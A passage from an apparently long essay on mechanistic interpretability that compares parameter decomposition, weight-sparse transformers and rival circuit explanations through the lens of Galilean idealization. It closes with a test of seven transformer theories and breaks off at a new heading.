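The return to a toy model in 2025 is compatible with the Galilean reading, because researchers can use a simple case to diagnose a failure in a complicated one and still want to explain the complicated one. Olah and colleagues needed a toy because its correct answer is known. Bricken and colleagues had used toy models in the same way in 2023, to check whether their autoencoders worked, and they call this crucial to their early progress. The return would count more strongly against the Galilean reading if Olah and colleagues had kept the 2022 network as it was. They changed its task and readout to make it more like a transformer, and within about a year Anthropic's researchers had tested the idea in a real transformer.

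The history of interference weights is the best example of Galilean idealization in this record. These weights follow from the 2022 equations, since features that share dimensions must have unwanted connections. Researchers noticed signs of them in a transformer, used a toy model to work out how they could arise, and then measured one doing harm in a trained network. This correction meets McMullin's two requirements, that it come from the model itself and that it prove fertile, although so far only in a one-layer transformer.

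The steps toward production models fit the reading less well. When physicists added relativity to Bohr's atom, they could keep the earlier correction for the motion of the nucleus. In interpretability, each gain came with a loss elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues reached a production model but studied only one layer of it. Ameisen and colleagues covered all the layers but held attention fixed and took one prompt at a time. Turner and colleagues studied every context at once, but in a network with one layer and no normalization. None of these studies combines a deep network, a full account of attention and a description that holds for all inputs.

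The aim changed most clearly with attribution graphs. A graph shows how a model reached one answer, which helps researchers find what went wrong in a particular case but cannot support the claims about every input that the team hoped to make in 2022. Olah and colleagues write that they studied single prompts mainly to avoid interference weights. In the replication project on Neuronpedia, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare understanding a model to biology, where researchers can learn a great deal about particular mechanisms without a complete description of the organism.

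Anthropic's researchers have not given up the larger aim. Olah and colleagues say that the most ambitious version of interpretability requires an account of the whole model, and Turner and colleagues still hope to read a network as one reads a computer program. Their intentions remain Galilean, even though other groups have changed strategy. In production models, however, they have answered a smaller question. On the original question, the most advanced result still concerns a single layer, as it did in 2023. The obstacle there is no longer just a shortage of features or computing power, because the units themselves may be wrong, and a larger dictionary of the same kind would not fix that.

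## Two other routes: decomposing weights and training simpler networks

If the features found in activations are the wrong units for describing a whole network, better ones might lie in its weights. Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for these units, aiming for a simpler description of an existing network. Another option is to train new networks that are simpler and easy to read. Researchers have pursued both approaches since 2025.

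### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long list and splits it into several lists of the same length, called components, which add up to the original. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which set out the idea in January 2025, also required that the network need as few components as possible to produce its output on any one input, and that each component be as simple as possible. For example, if a network has learned that the sky is blue, one component might hold that fact, even if the relevant weights are in several layers. Researchers could then delete the component without changing what the network does on inputs that do not use the fact.

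The earlier network with W = [1, −1] splits into two components, [1, 0] and [0, −1], one per feature. When only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the network outputs (0.8, 0) with or without the second component. When the features are active at 0.8 and 0.5, the whole network outputs (0.3, 0), and deleting the second component changes this to (0.8, 0), so both components are needed. The aim is to describe what the network does, including its mistakes, even though (0.8, 0) is closer to the input.

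The January 2025 method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), estimates each component's effect from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the weights change. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. The team tested APD on three toy networks: the 2022 model of superposition, a network that computes the ReLU of 100 inputs with 50 neurons, and a version of that 50-neuron network whose functions span several layers. In each case APD found the mechanisms the researchers expected, with small errors. For the 2022 model, those mechanisms were the columns of W. The 50-neuron network probably gained its advantage by correcting leaks, so it is a weaker test than it seemed at the time.

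*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems that made APD impractical. First, every component is as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. Second, researchers have to specify in advance how many components are active, and APD finds the right answer only within a narrow range of settings. Third, gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of deleting a component.

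Their own method, SPD, published in June 2025, splits each table of weights separately into subcomponents of the form uvᵀ. A subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations point along the direction v and writes that amount along the direction u. For a table with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to specify, compared with about 2.4 million for the full table.

SPD also replaces gradients with a test that partly or fully removes subcomponents. A small helper network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance on a given input, from 0 to 1. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1 and penalizes any change in the output. Another penalty keeps the importances low. In the two-feature example, when only the first feature is active, the output is (0.8, 0) with weights [1, −m] for any m between 0 and 1,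 so the second component has an importance of 0 on that input.

SPD found the expected mechanisms in all three of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones that APD could hardly handle. Bushnaq and colleagues expected that applying SPD to larger models would require more stable training and a way to group subcomponents that belong to the same mechanism. In the toy networks, the researchers already knew the groups.

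### Reaching a small language model

Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025). They began with a toy model that has two attention layers and no neurons. In each training sequence, a special token appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the network has to output the token that followed it the first time. It can do this only by moving information in two steps, from the special token to the one after it and from there to the end, so the researchers knew which circuit to expect, and SPD recovered it. Five of the six attention tables needed one subcomponent each, while the sixth needed 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens.

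Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the two that responded only to Bryant's name made the model much less likely to answer "basketball", with little effect on the sentence about golf. After a similar edit for Woods, the model could still name him as the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had weakened only the link from his name to the sport.

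Processing two sentences uses very little of GPT-2 Small, and a decomposition can turn the unused weights into computation that the original model never performed. Christensen and Smith changed the training to discourage this, but they had no ground truth to compare their results with, and they note that it is hard to establish even for toy transformers. Their evidence comes mainly from deletions.

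Deleting parts of a network can mislead when their effects cancel. Suppose 100 parts each change an output by 0.1, half of them upward and half downward. Deleting all 100 changes nothing, and keeping a random fraction of each typically shifts the output by only about 0.3. Deleting just the 50 that push upward shifts it by 5, but random trials would almost never include that combination.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, addressed this with adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). During training, VPD searches for the most damaging way to delete supposedly unimportant subcomponents and adjusts the decomposition to withstand that deletion. They applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. VPD decomposed the 24 weight tables inside the layers, which hold about 28 million of these parameters,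 but not the table that represents the tokens.

The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 used on each token. Since nobody knows the model's true mechanisms, the main test is whether the important subcomponents reproduce its behavior. The last column of the table shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| What the model runs on | Loss | Equivalent stage of training |
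|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important subcomponents, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

By this measure, the 205 subcomponents leave out a lot. Braun and colleagues point out that an earlier sparse autoencoder with 16 million features recovered only 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD replaced every layer. The two models differ so much in size that this comparison is weak evidence of how VPD would do on a large model.

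The decomposition is also fragile. After 20 steps of searching for damaging deletions, the difference between its predictions and the original model's, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, which means the predictions had almost nothing in common. So some supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a lot in certain combinations.

### How an explanation can be too short

One of the case studies shows why adversarial testing is worth the effort. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues searched, without any adversarial test, for the fewest subcomponents that would preserve this prediction, and found six. Four carry information about "princess" forward to the next word, and two respond to "lost". Using only these six raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. The same six also worked for "The lady lost".

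This explanation is incomplete. When an adversary chose which other subcomponents to switch on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents promote "her" without suppressing the parts of the network that promote other words. A search that included adversarial tests kept 150 subcomponents, and even then an adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. The researchers did not try to explain all 150.

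Robustness to deletions would also help with a weakness of attribution graphs, which is that each explanation holds for only one prompt. If the unimportant subcomponents make no difference in any combination, researchers can add the parts that explain one prompt to the parts that explain another, and the resulting set will work for both. In principle, they could continue until they had described the whole network. Braun and colleagues don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough for this. They also doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary could exploit random interference in circuits the network is not using and make them reject a good decomposition.

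VPD does have two clear advantages over the feature dictionaries that researchers have used on production models. It decomposes attention the same way it decomposes neurons, and it can find mechanisms that span several attention heads. Researchers studying one head at a time could miss such mechanisms, for instance a pair of subcomponents that makes the model attend to recent words.

The other advantage is less feature splitting. When Braun and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, VPD still used about the same number, because it switches unimportant subcomponents partly on during training. If it replaced one mechanism with ten near-copies, each important on a different tenth of the inputs, the nine unimportant copies would run at half strength on average, and the output would be about 5.5 times the correct size.

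VPD gives a stable number of parts for a given network. This weakens the pluralist argument of Williams and colleagues, who took feature splitting as a sign that a network may have no uniquely correct set of parts. But the number is stable only under VPD's own definition of a simple part, and Braun and colleagues say they have no principled measure of simplicity and are not confident that their choice is the best.

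### Is the method ready for larger models?

When the team announced VPD in May 2026, they described parameter decomposition as more or less ready to use at scale on models that people care about. They are more cautious in their paper, where they call the 67-million-parameter model small and suggest that a larger one may need better searches for damaging deletions and better predictions of importance. They also say that they have traced which subcomponents influence which others but have not explained the computation, which would require describing how subcomponents interact inside each neuron's nonlinear function.

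In the discussion after the announcement, a reader objected that VPD seems to rely on each part mattering for only a few tokens, while the circuits behind deceptive behavior, if a model had them, might be active much more often. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find parts that are nearly always in use, such as the pair that attends to recent words, whose members matter on about 97% and nearly 100% of tokens. The researcher accepted that VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if all of them were always active, a case that can't be ruled out in advance.

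As a more practical test, Braun and colleagues edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons and changed its write direction so that the model tended to complete them as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning still did better than the manual edit on nearby text, but not on text elsewhere. The researchers say they picked an easy case, so the result is modest evidence that they understand the part they edited.

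Other methods for decomposing weights followed later in 2026. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) decomposes weights to extract circuits. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each component by what it reads from the activations, when it matters and what it writes back. This description suggests that accounts of weights and accounts of activations can be parts of one model.

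The sequence from APD to VPD fits the Galilean reading better than the history of sparse autoencoders does. The researchers kept the same aim throughout, and each new method removed obstacles they had identified in the previous one. The weak point is the step from toy networks to language models, because success on a toy network shows that a method can find separate mechanisms when they exist, but a language model may not have them. Braun and colleagues assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and without that assumption the method would have nothing to find.

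### Networks with most of their weights removed

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues hoped to train a weak but readable language model and use it as an answer key for ordinary ones, but Bricken and colleagues later gave up this plan. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI revived it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by restricting the connections between neurons. At every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

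Removing most of the weights deals directly with the interference weights that troubled Anthropic's researchers. A member of the OpenAI team writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that it is a straightforward way to be sure none remain.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same training loss.

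The circuit for quote marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quote mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where the model uses it.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and predicts two if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model made it.

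Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the models larger improves both, but the team has not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even the small models spread some concepts over several neurons when the task is more complex. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They would like to train a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, and hope to find the same circuits in ordinary networks.

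### Checking the circuits and the weights

A small circuit can also misrepresent how a model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task. The task was to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. No language model learns to do this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

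In another of Drori's tests, sentences mentioned two people, and the correct pronoun matched the gender of the first. The search for a circuit used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits it found did this, and failed when both people had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those cases, so it must have been using a different method.

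The six subcomponents for "princess" had the same fault. In both cases, researchers searched for a small set of parts that gives the right answer and found one, but the network does not rely on those parts in the same way. Drori blames the search rather than sparse training, and thinks the next step is to repeat the comparison with ordinary networks using a stricter test.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where a rule applied, and separately only where it did not. If the rule is good, restoring the weight should recover at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and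 at most 25% in the second.

For example, one weight in the OpenAI model matters only at the Python keywords "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine incoming weights, and different ones matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a successful rule. It includes a sparse and an ordinary network that Drori trained on the same simple stories, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model.

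| Network | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, ordinary | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of a sparse transformer's weights have a single short description. Under the strictest test, the rates are lower, at 9.6% and 15%. The rates under less strict tests also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four networks stays the same. The difference between sparse and ordinary networks is therefore more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

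These rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. On the other hand, they can refer only to nearby words and symbols, so a weight that depends on meaning would count as a failure even if a person could easily describe it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to use the same test on ordinary language models once someone finds a better way to divide up those models' weights, which is the goal of parameter decomposition.

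### Galileo's thin media

McMullin's account of Galilean idealization distinguishes between simplifying how we represent an object and simplifying the problem situation (*Galilean Idealization Handout*, 2026). The first is construct idealization. For example, Bohr treated the nucleus as if it were at rest, though real nuclei move. The second is causal idealization, which scientists usually carry out by experiment.

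Parameter decomposition is construct idealization, because it leaves the language model unchanged and omits things only from the description. Sparse training is closer to causal idealization, because researchers build a real network, the sparse transformer, without a complication, much as Galileo chose thin media to reduce resistance.

Galileo wanted to learn about falling in general, including falling through air. According to Bakshi, McMullin credits him with the insight that one has to study causes separately and then combine them. The equation for a body falling through a thin medium shows why this works. With a resistance of 0.1 per second, the body reaches 9.33 meters per second after one second. With a resistance of 0.05 it reaches 9.56, and with 0.01 it reaches 9.75. As the resistance decreases, the speed approaches the vacuum value of 9.8. Anyone who knows the resistance of air can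 start from the vacuum case and calculate the speed in air, because gravity pulls on the body in the same way whatever the medium.

Sparse training, by contrast, may change the rest of the network. A network that can keep only one weight in 1,000 might learn a different method for a task rather than a cleaner version of the usual one. The 2022 toy model gives some reason to worry about this, since small changes in how often features occurred could switch it abruptly from one arrangement to another.

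Some evidence suggests that sparse and ordinary networks work alike. Ordinary models of similar ability also fail to track brackets in long lists, as the sparse circuit predicts. This successful prediction supports the sparse model, although other ways of counting brackets could fail on long lists too.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations at each layer. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quote mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the sparse and ordinary models represent some of the same information. They are weaker evidence that the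 models compute with it in the same way, because they trained the sparse models to match the ordinary one.

Drori's study of individual weights supports the opposite conclusion. It compares two networks with the same architecture that learned from the same stories. The share of weights that reliably have a short description is 9.6% in the sparsely trained network and 1.5% in the other. Readable weights are thus mostly a product of sparse training, and by Earman's rule researchers should not expect them in ordinary networks. The methods that sparse networks use, such as averaging a signal for brackets, could still appear in ordinary networks.

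The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the neurons of ordinary language models describe circuits about as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. If so, researchers might find small circuits in ordinary networks without special training, and could compare them directly with circuits in sparse networks.

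A closer counterpart to Galileo's experiments would be a series of networks, each keeping more of its weights than the last. Gao and colleagues have trained models at several levels of sparsity, but used them to compare ability with circuit size. If researchers followed the quote-mark circuit through such a series, they could see whether it gradually gains connections or is replaced by a different method before the series reaches an ordinary network.

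## Whether the disagreement between models is permanent

Finding that sparse and ordinary networks close quotation marks in different ways, or that one network has two circuits for the job, would not by itself support the multiple-models reading. Levins argued for keeping several models because modelers' aims conflict. Researchers can also end up with rival accounts of a network because they have too little data, or because several descriptions fit it equally well, as Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics fit the same motions.

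| Why there are several models | Effect of more or better evidence | Cost of keeping only one |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data, or tests too weak to tell the models apart | Rules some models out | None, once the evidence is in |
| Many equivalent descriptions | Cannot choose between them | Small, because one can translate between them |
| Conflicting aims | Improves each model but leaves the conflict | Some purpose goes badly served |

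*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly distinguishes estimation errors, which ordinary statistical practice can reduce, from cases where incompatible explanations fit a network equally well. Neither gives a reason like Levins's for keeping several models permanently.

### Counting the explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough to search exhaustively.

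The researchers searched in two ways. In the first, they ran every sub-network on its own and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the activations of each neuron in these circuits. This gave 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

The other search started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. To test a match, the team copied the neurons' activations on one input into the network's run on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 matches that passed, some for each algorithm.

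Larger networks had far more explanations. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. Language models do many tasks with the same weights, so they might have fewer explanations per task than these results suggest. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers.

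More data would not resolve the disagreement, since XOR has only four possible inputs (though Méloux and colleagues also added some noise). They deliberately held the goal and the type of simplification fixed, so conflicting aims are not the cause either, which leaves equivalent descriptions as the explanation.

A network with four neurons shows how they arise. For inputs a and b, let the output be

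ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

and count anything above 1/2 as a 1. The first two neurons compute XOR as "at least one input, but not both". The last two compute it as "a without b, or b without a". Each pair works alone, and six of the sixteen possible subsets of neurons give the right answer on every input. The neurons also have more than one reading. ReLU(a + b) can be 0, 1 or 2, so a researcher can call it OR by counting everything above 0 as on, or AND by counting only 2. In the full network, both readings are consistent with the output.

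This network uses both algorithms. The two explanations conflict only if each is taken to be the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more varied interventions as a remedy. Deleting either pair of neurons changes no answers, so that test alone would suggest that neither pair matters. But deleting both pairs and then restoring either one brings back the right answers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites Heimersheim and Nanda's more general point that disrupting components reveals those that work in series, while restoring them reveals those that work in parallel.

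### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. They searched for a small set of connections that could pick the right name with all other connections cut. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both picked the right name every time and shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many, and argue that superposition makes such alternatives likely.

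One of the study's own controls is a reason for caution. With the first set deleted and everything else running, GPT-2 picked the right name 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. The second set works in isolation but apparently doesn't serve as a backup within the rest of the network. Like Drori's circuit for a nonsense task, it may give the right answer without being what the model relies on. Some of the multiple explanations may therefore come from a weak test. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and also found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they cannot all be equivalent descriptions.

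In other cases the rival explanations turn out to be parts of a single one. Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change needs, using two-step questions such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This often made the model give the answer to the first step, such as "France" instead of "Paris".

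Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Across three small models, the full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 questions. On 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model had been less confident, but only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident.

Yavuz treats the link with confidence as exploratory, but it would arise if the neurons' effects simply added up, which they roughly did. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 4.5, any five neurons reverse it, and the group of 12 contains two separate sets of five. If the lead is 8.5, reversing it takes nine neurons, so any two such sets must overlap. One list of each neuron's contribution covers both sets, so two rival models aren't needed.

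### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem on a larger scale. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared portion was 42% for a layer of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per autoencoder, and 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Many of the unshared features were still interpretable, judging by a language model's attempts to describe them.

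Longer training increased the overlap, so insufficient training explains part of the disagreement. But larger dictionaries reduced the overlap, when one would expect them to increase it if autoencoders were converging on a single true list.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. (Their matching rule was more lenient because it compared only the directions used for rebuilding and let several features share one match.) As they increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of these unstable features fell and then leveled off at about 8%, so more data of the same kind seems unlikely to remove the rest.

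The remaining disagreement seems to be largely between equivalent descriptions. Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, the space they spanned together did. For example, two autoencoders might each cover a plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, with one set rotated 60 degrees from the other. Every direction's closest counterpart then has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the 0.7 rule the autoencoders share no features, although they describe the same plane. When Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 20 features confined to a plane and 80 others spread more widely, autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that unstable features can arise this way, but it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 does.

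Two further results make the unstable features less of a problem. Removing them affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did. When the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, so stability reflects something the trained model learned.

### An explanation that fits the data and is wrong

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, shows that a model can match a network's outputs without computing them the same way. The network in its example computes the absolute value of each input x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on the network's inputs and outputs normally finds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) as the two features for each input.

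Olah then repeated one data point so that it made up about 5% of the training data. Its first three inputs were 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder memorized this point by developing a new feature that recognized it and produced all three outputs at once. This lowers the penalty on active features, since the point now needs one active feature instead of three. But the network being explained had not memorized the point and has no such feature.

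The mistake shows up if the input changes slightly. When the first input drops from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). A memorizing feature of the form ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes equally to all three outputs, gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A test that varies the input in this way can therefore reject the memorizing description. More samples from the same data would not provide that test, because the repeated point would still appear unchanged.

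Olah proposes fixing this by training the transcoder to match both the network's outputs and how they respond to small changes in its inputs. In the toy model, this removed the memorizing feature but left some others slightly distorted. He doesn't want a perfect match in real networks, because superposition adds small responses that have no useful role.

Olah distinguishes unfaithful explanations from ones that are merely more complicated than necessary. Describing a circular feature with many separate directions may only make the network harder to understand. A transcoder that uses a different mechanism from the network can mislead researchers about inputs they have not tested. That is a reason to discard such a transcoder, even for researchers who accept keeping several partial models.

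### What separately trained networks share

If much of the disagreement comes from equivalent descriptions, researchers could look for what stays the same across them. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, searches for small subspaces of a network's activations that are necessary and sufficient for a task.

The simplest experiment used a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose the day after a sunny day is sunny 90% of the time, and the day after a rainy day is rainy 80% of the time. In the long run, 67% of days are sunny. If today is sunny, the chance of sun is above that average by 33 percentage points today, 23 tomorrow and 16 the day after. The gap is multiplied each day by 0.7, which is an eigenvalue of the chain and stays the same however the weather is represented.

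A chain with four states has three such factors. Schiffman trained three transformers on one such chain, starting each from different random weights. Their final weights were almost unrelated. In each network, three of the 64 dimensions were enough to do the task, and removing those three reduced performance to chance. The three networks' subspaces were nearly perpendicular to one another, but their contents matched almost perfectly after a change of coordinates (average correlation about 0.99), and all had close to the correct three factors.

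In a harder task, addition that wraps around at 53 like the hours on a clock, every network learned to use rotations, but networks varied in which rotations they used and how many. They also added spare rotations if training continued with weight decay, which penalizes squared weights. One rotation of strength s adds s² to the penalty, while n rotations of strength s/n add n(s/n)², or s²/n. So a penalty meant to keep weights small can favor redundancy, and a circuit search in a redundant network has several correct answers to find.

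Schiffman also studied six language models, from GPT-2 Small to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. In each, a single direction largely determined whether the verb agreed with a singular or plural subject. Reversing it made the models write phrases like "all men is created equal". The positions of the same sentences along this direction correlated across model families, with coefficients between 0.62 and 0.94. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, pairs of subspaces totaling 16 to 143 dimensions carried most of the computation. Chen and colleagues' barely overlapping circuits might pass through the same small subspaces, but neither study tested this.

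This is good evidence for convergence, but only on narrow tasks. Schiffman had to choose each task and define its right answers before searching, so the method does not produce a list of everything a network does. The clock networks were also alike only at a fairly abstract level. They all used rotations, but an engineer editing one of them would still need to know which rotations it used.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that a network's behavior on a given set of inputs has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure. They judge other explanations by how closely each one's intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer, which excludes explanations that reproduce only the outputs. For the four-neuron XOR network, though, the explanation that matches everything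 has to include all four neurons. In a large model, such an explanation might be too long to use, and people would still choose shorter ones to suit their purposes.

### Seven theories of the transformer

Rival models of features are hard to compare directly because nobody knows a language model's true features. Theories about which tasks transformers can do are easier to test. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026) examines seven of these theories using 19 kinds of task. It first works out whether each kind of task should be easy or hard under each theory, proving some new results to fill the gaps. It then checks the predictions in three experiments: training small transformers on each task, training others on short inputs and testing them on inputs up to eight times as long, and giving the tasks to five large language models with step-by-step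 reasoning turned off.

The table gives the number of correct predictions. For comparison, the last row shows how many someone would get right by calling every task hard.

| Theory | Main simplification | Small transformers (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Language models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention selects a single position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | A shallow logic circuit that cannot count | 12 | 8 | 8 |
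| TC⁰ | A shallow logic circuit that can count | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Attention only averages over earlier positions | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Positions exchange messages and can compute anything in between | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later text | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Tasks are hard if small input changes often alter the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
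| (Call everything hard) | | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP makes the most accurate predictions among the theories that cover every task, but on language models even C-RASP does worse than a rule that predicts every task is hard. In the first experiment, most of the others barely beat that rule, if at all.

Real attention can both select particular positions and average over many, and each theory fails on tasks that need the ability it leaves out. Deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros requires combining information from many positions. Under theories in which attention selects a fixed number of positions, this task should be hard, but small transformers learned it. C-RASP correctly predicts that they can, but because its attention only averages, it wrongly predicts that transformers cannot look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word.

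The disagreement seems to exist because the science is unfinished. Altabaa and colleagues want a unified theory and list what it should contain, including attention that can both average and look things up, and an account of which solutions training can find. The last item matters because adding lookup to C-RASP would not be enough. C-RASP would then correctly predict that one lookup is easy, but it would presumably also predict that chains of two or three lookups are easy. The small transformers did not learn these chains reliably, although transformers can in principle do them. C-RASP currently predicts correctly that the chains are hard, but probably for the wrong reason, since it cannot do even one lookup.

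Combining the theories doesn't seem to give better predictions than using the best one alone, unlike combining the National Weather Service's three models. In the first experiment, a simple majority vote among the theories that apply would predict 12 of the 19 tasks correctly, with one tie, while C-RASP alone predicts 16 correctly. A more sophisticated way of combining the theories might do better.

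There could still be a lasting conflict between realism and ease of proof. Treating attention as the choice of a single position lets theorists use established tools from logic, which a more realistic theory might have to give up. But proofs about realistic attention have been possible so far. Altabaa and colleagues proved that, for a family of lookup tasks indexed by m, one realistic attention head needs a width proportional to m, whereas a C-RASP program needs a size of at least about 2ᵐ/m. Ignoring constants, at m = 20 the head needs a width of 20 and the program needs a size of at least roughly 52,000.

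### Which aims really conflict?

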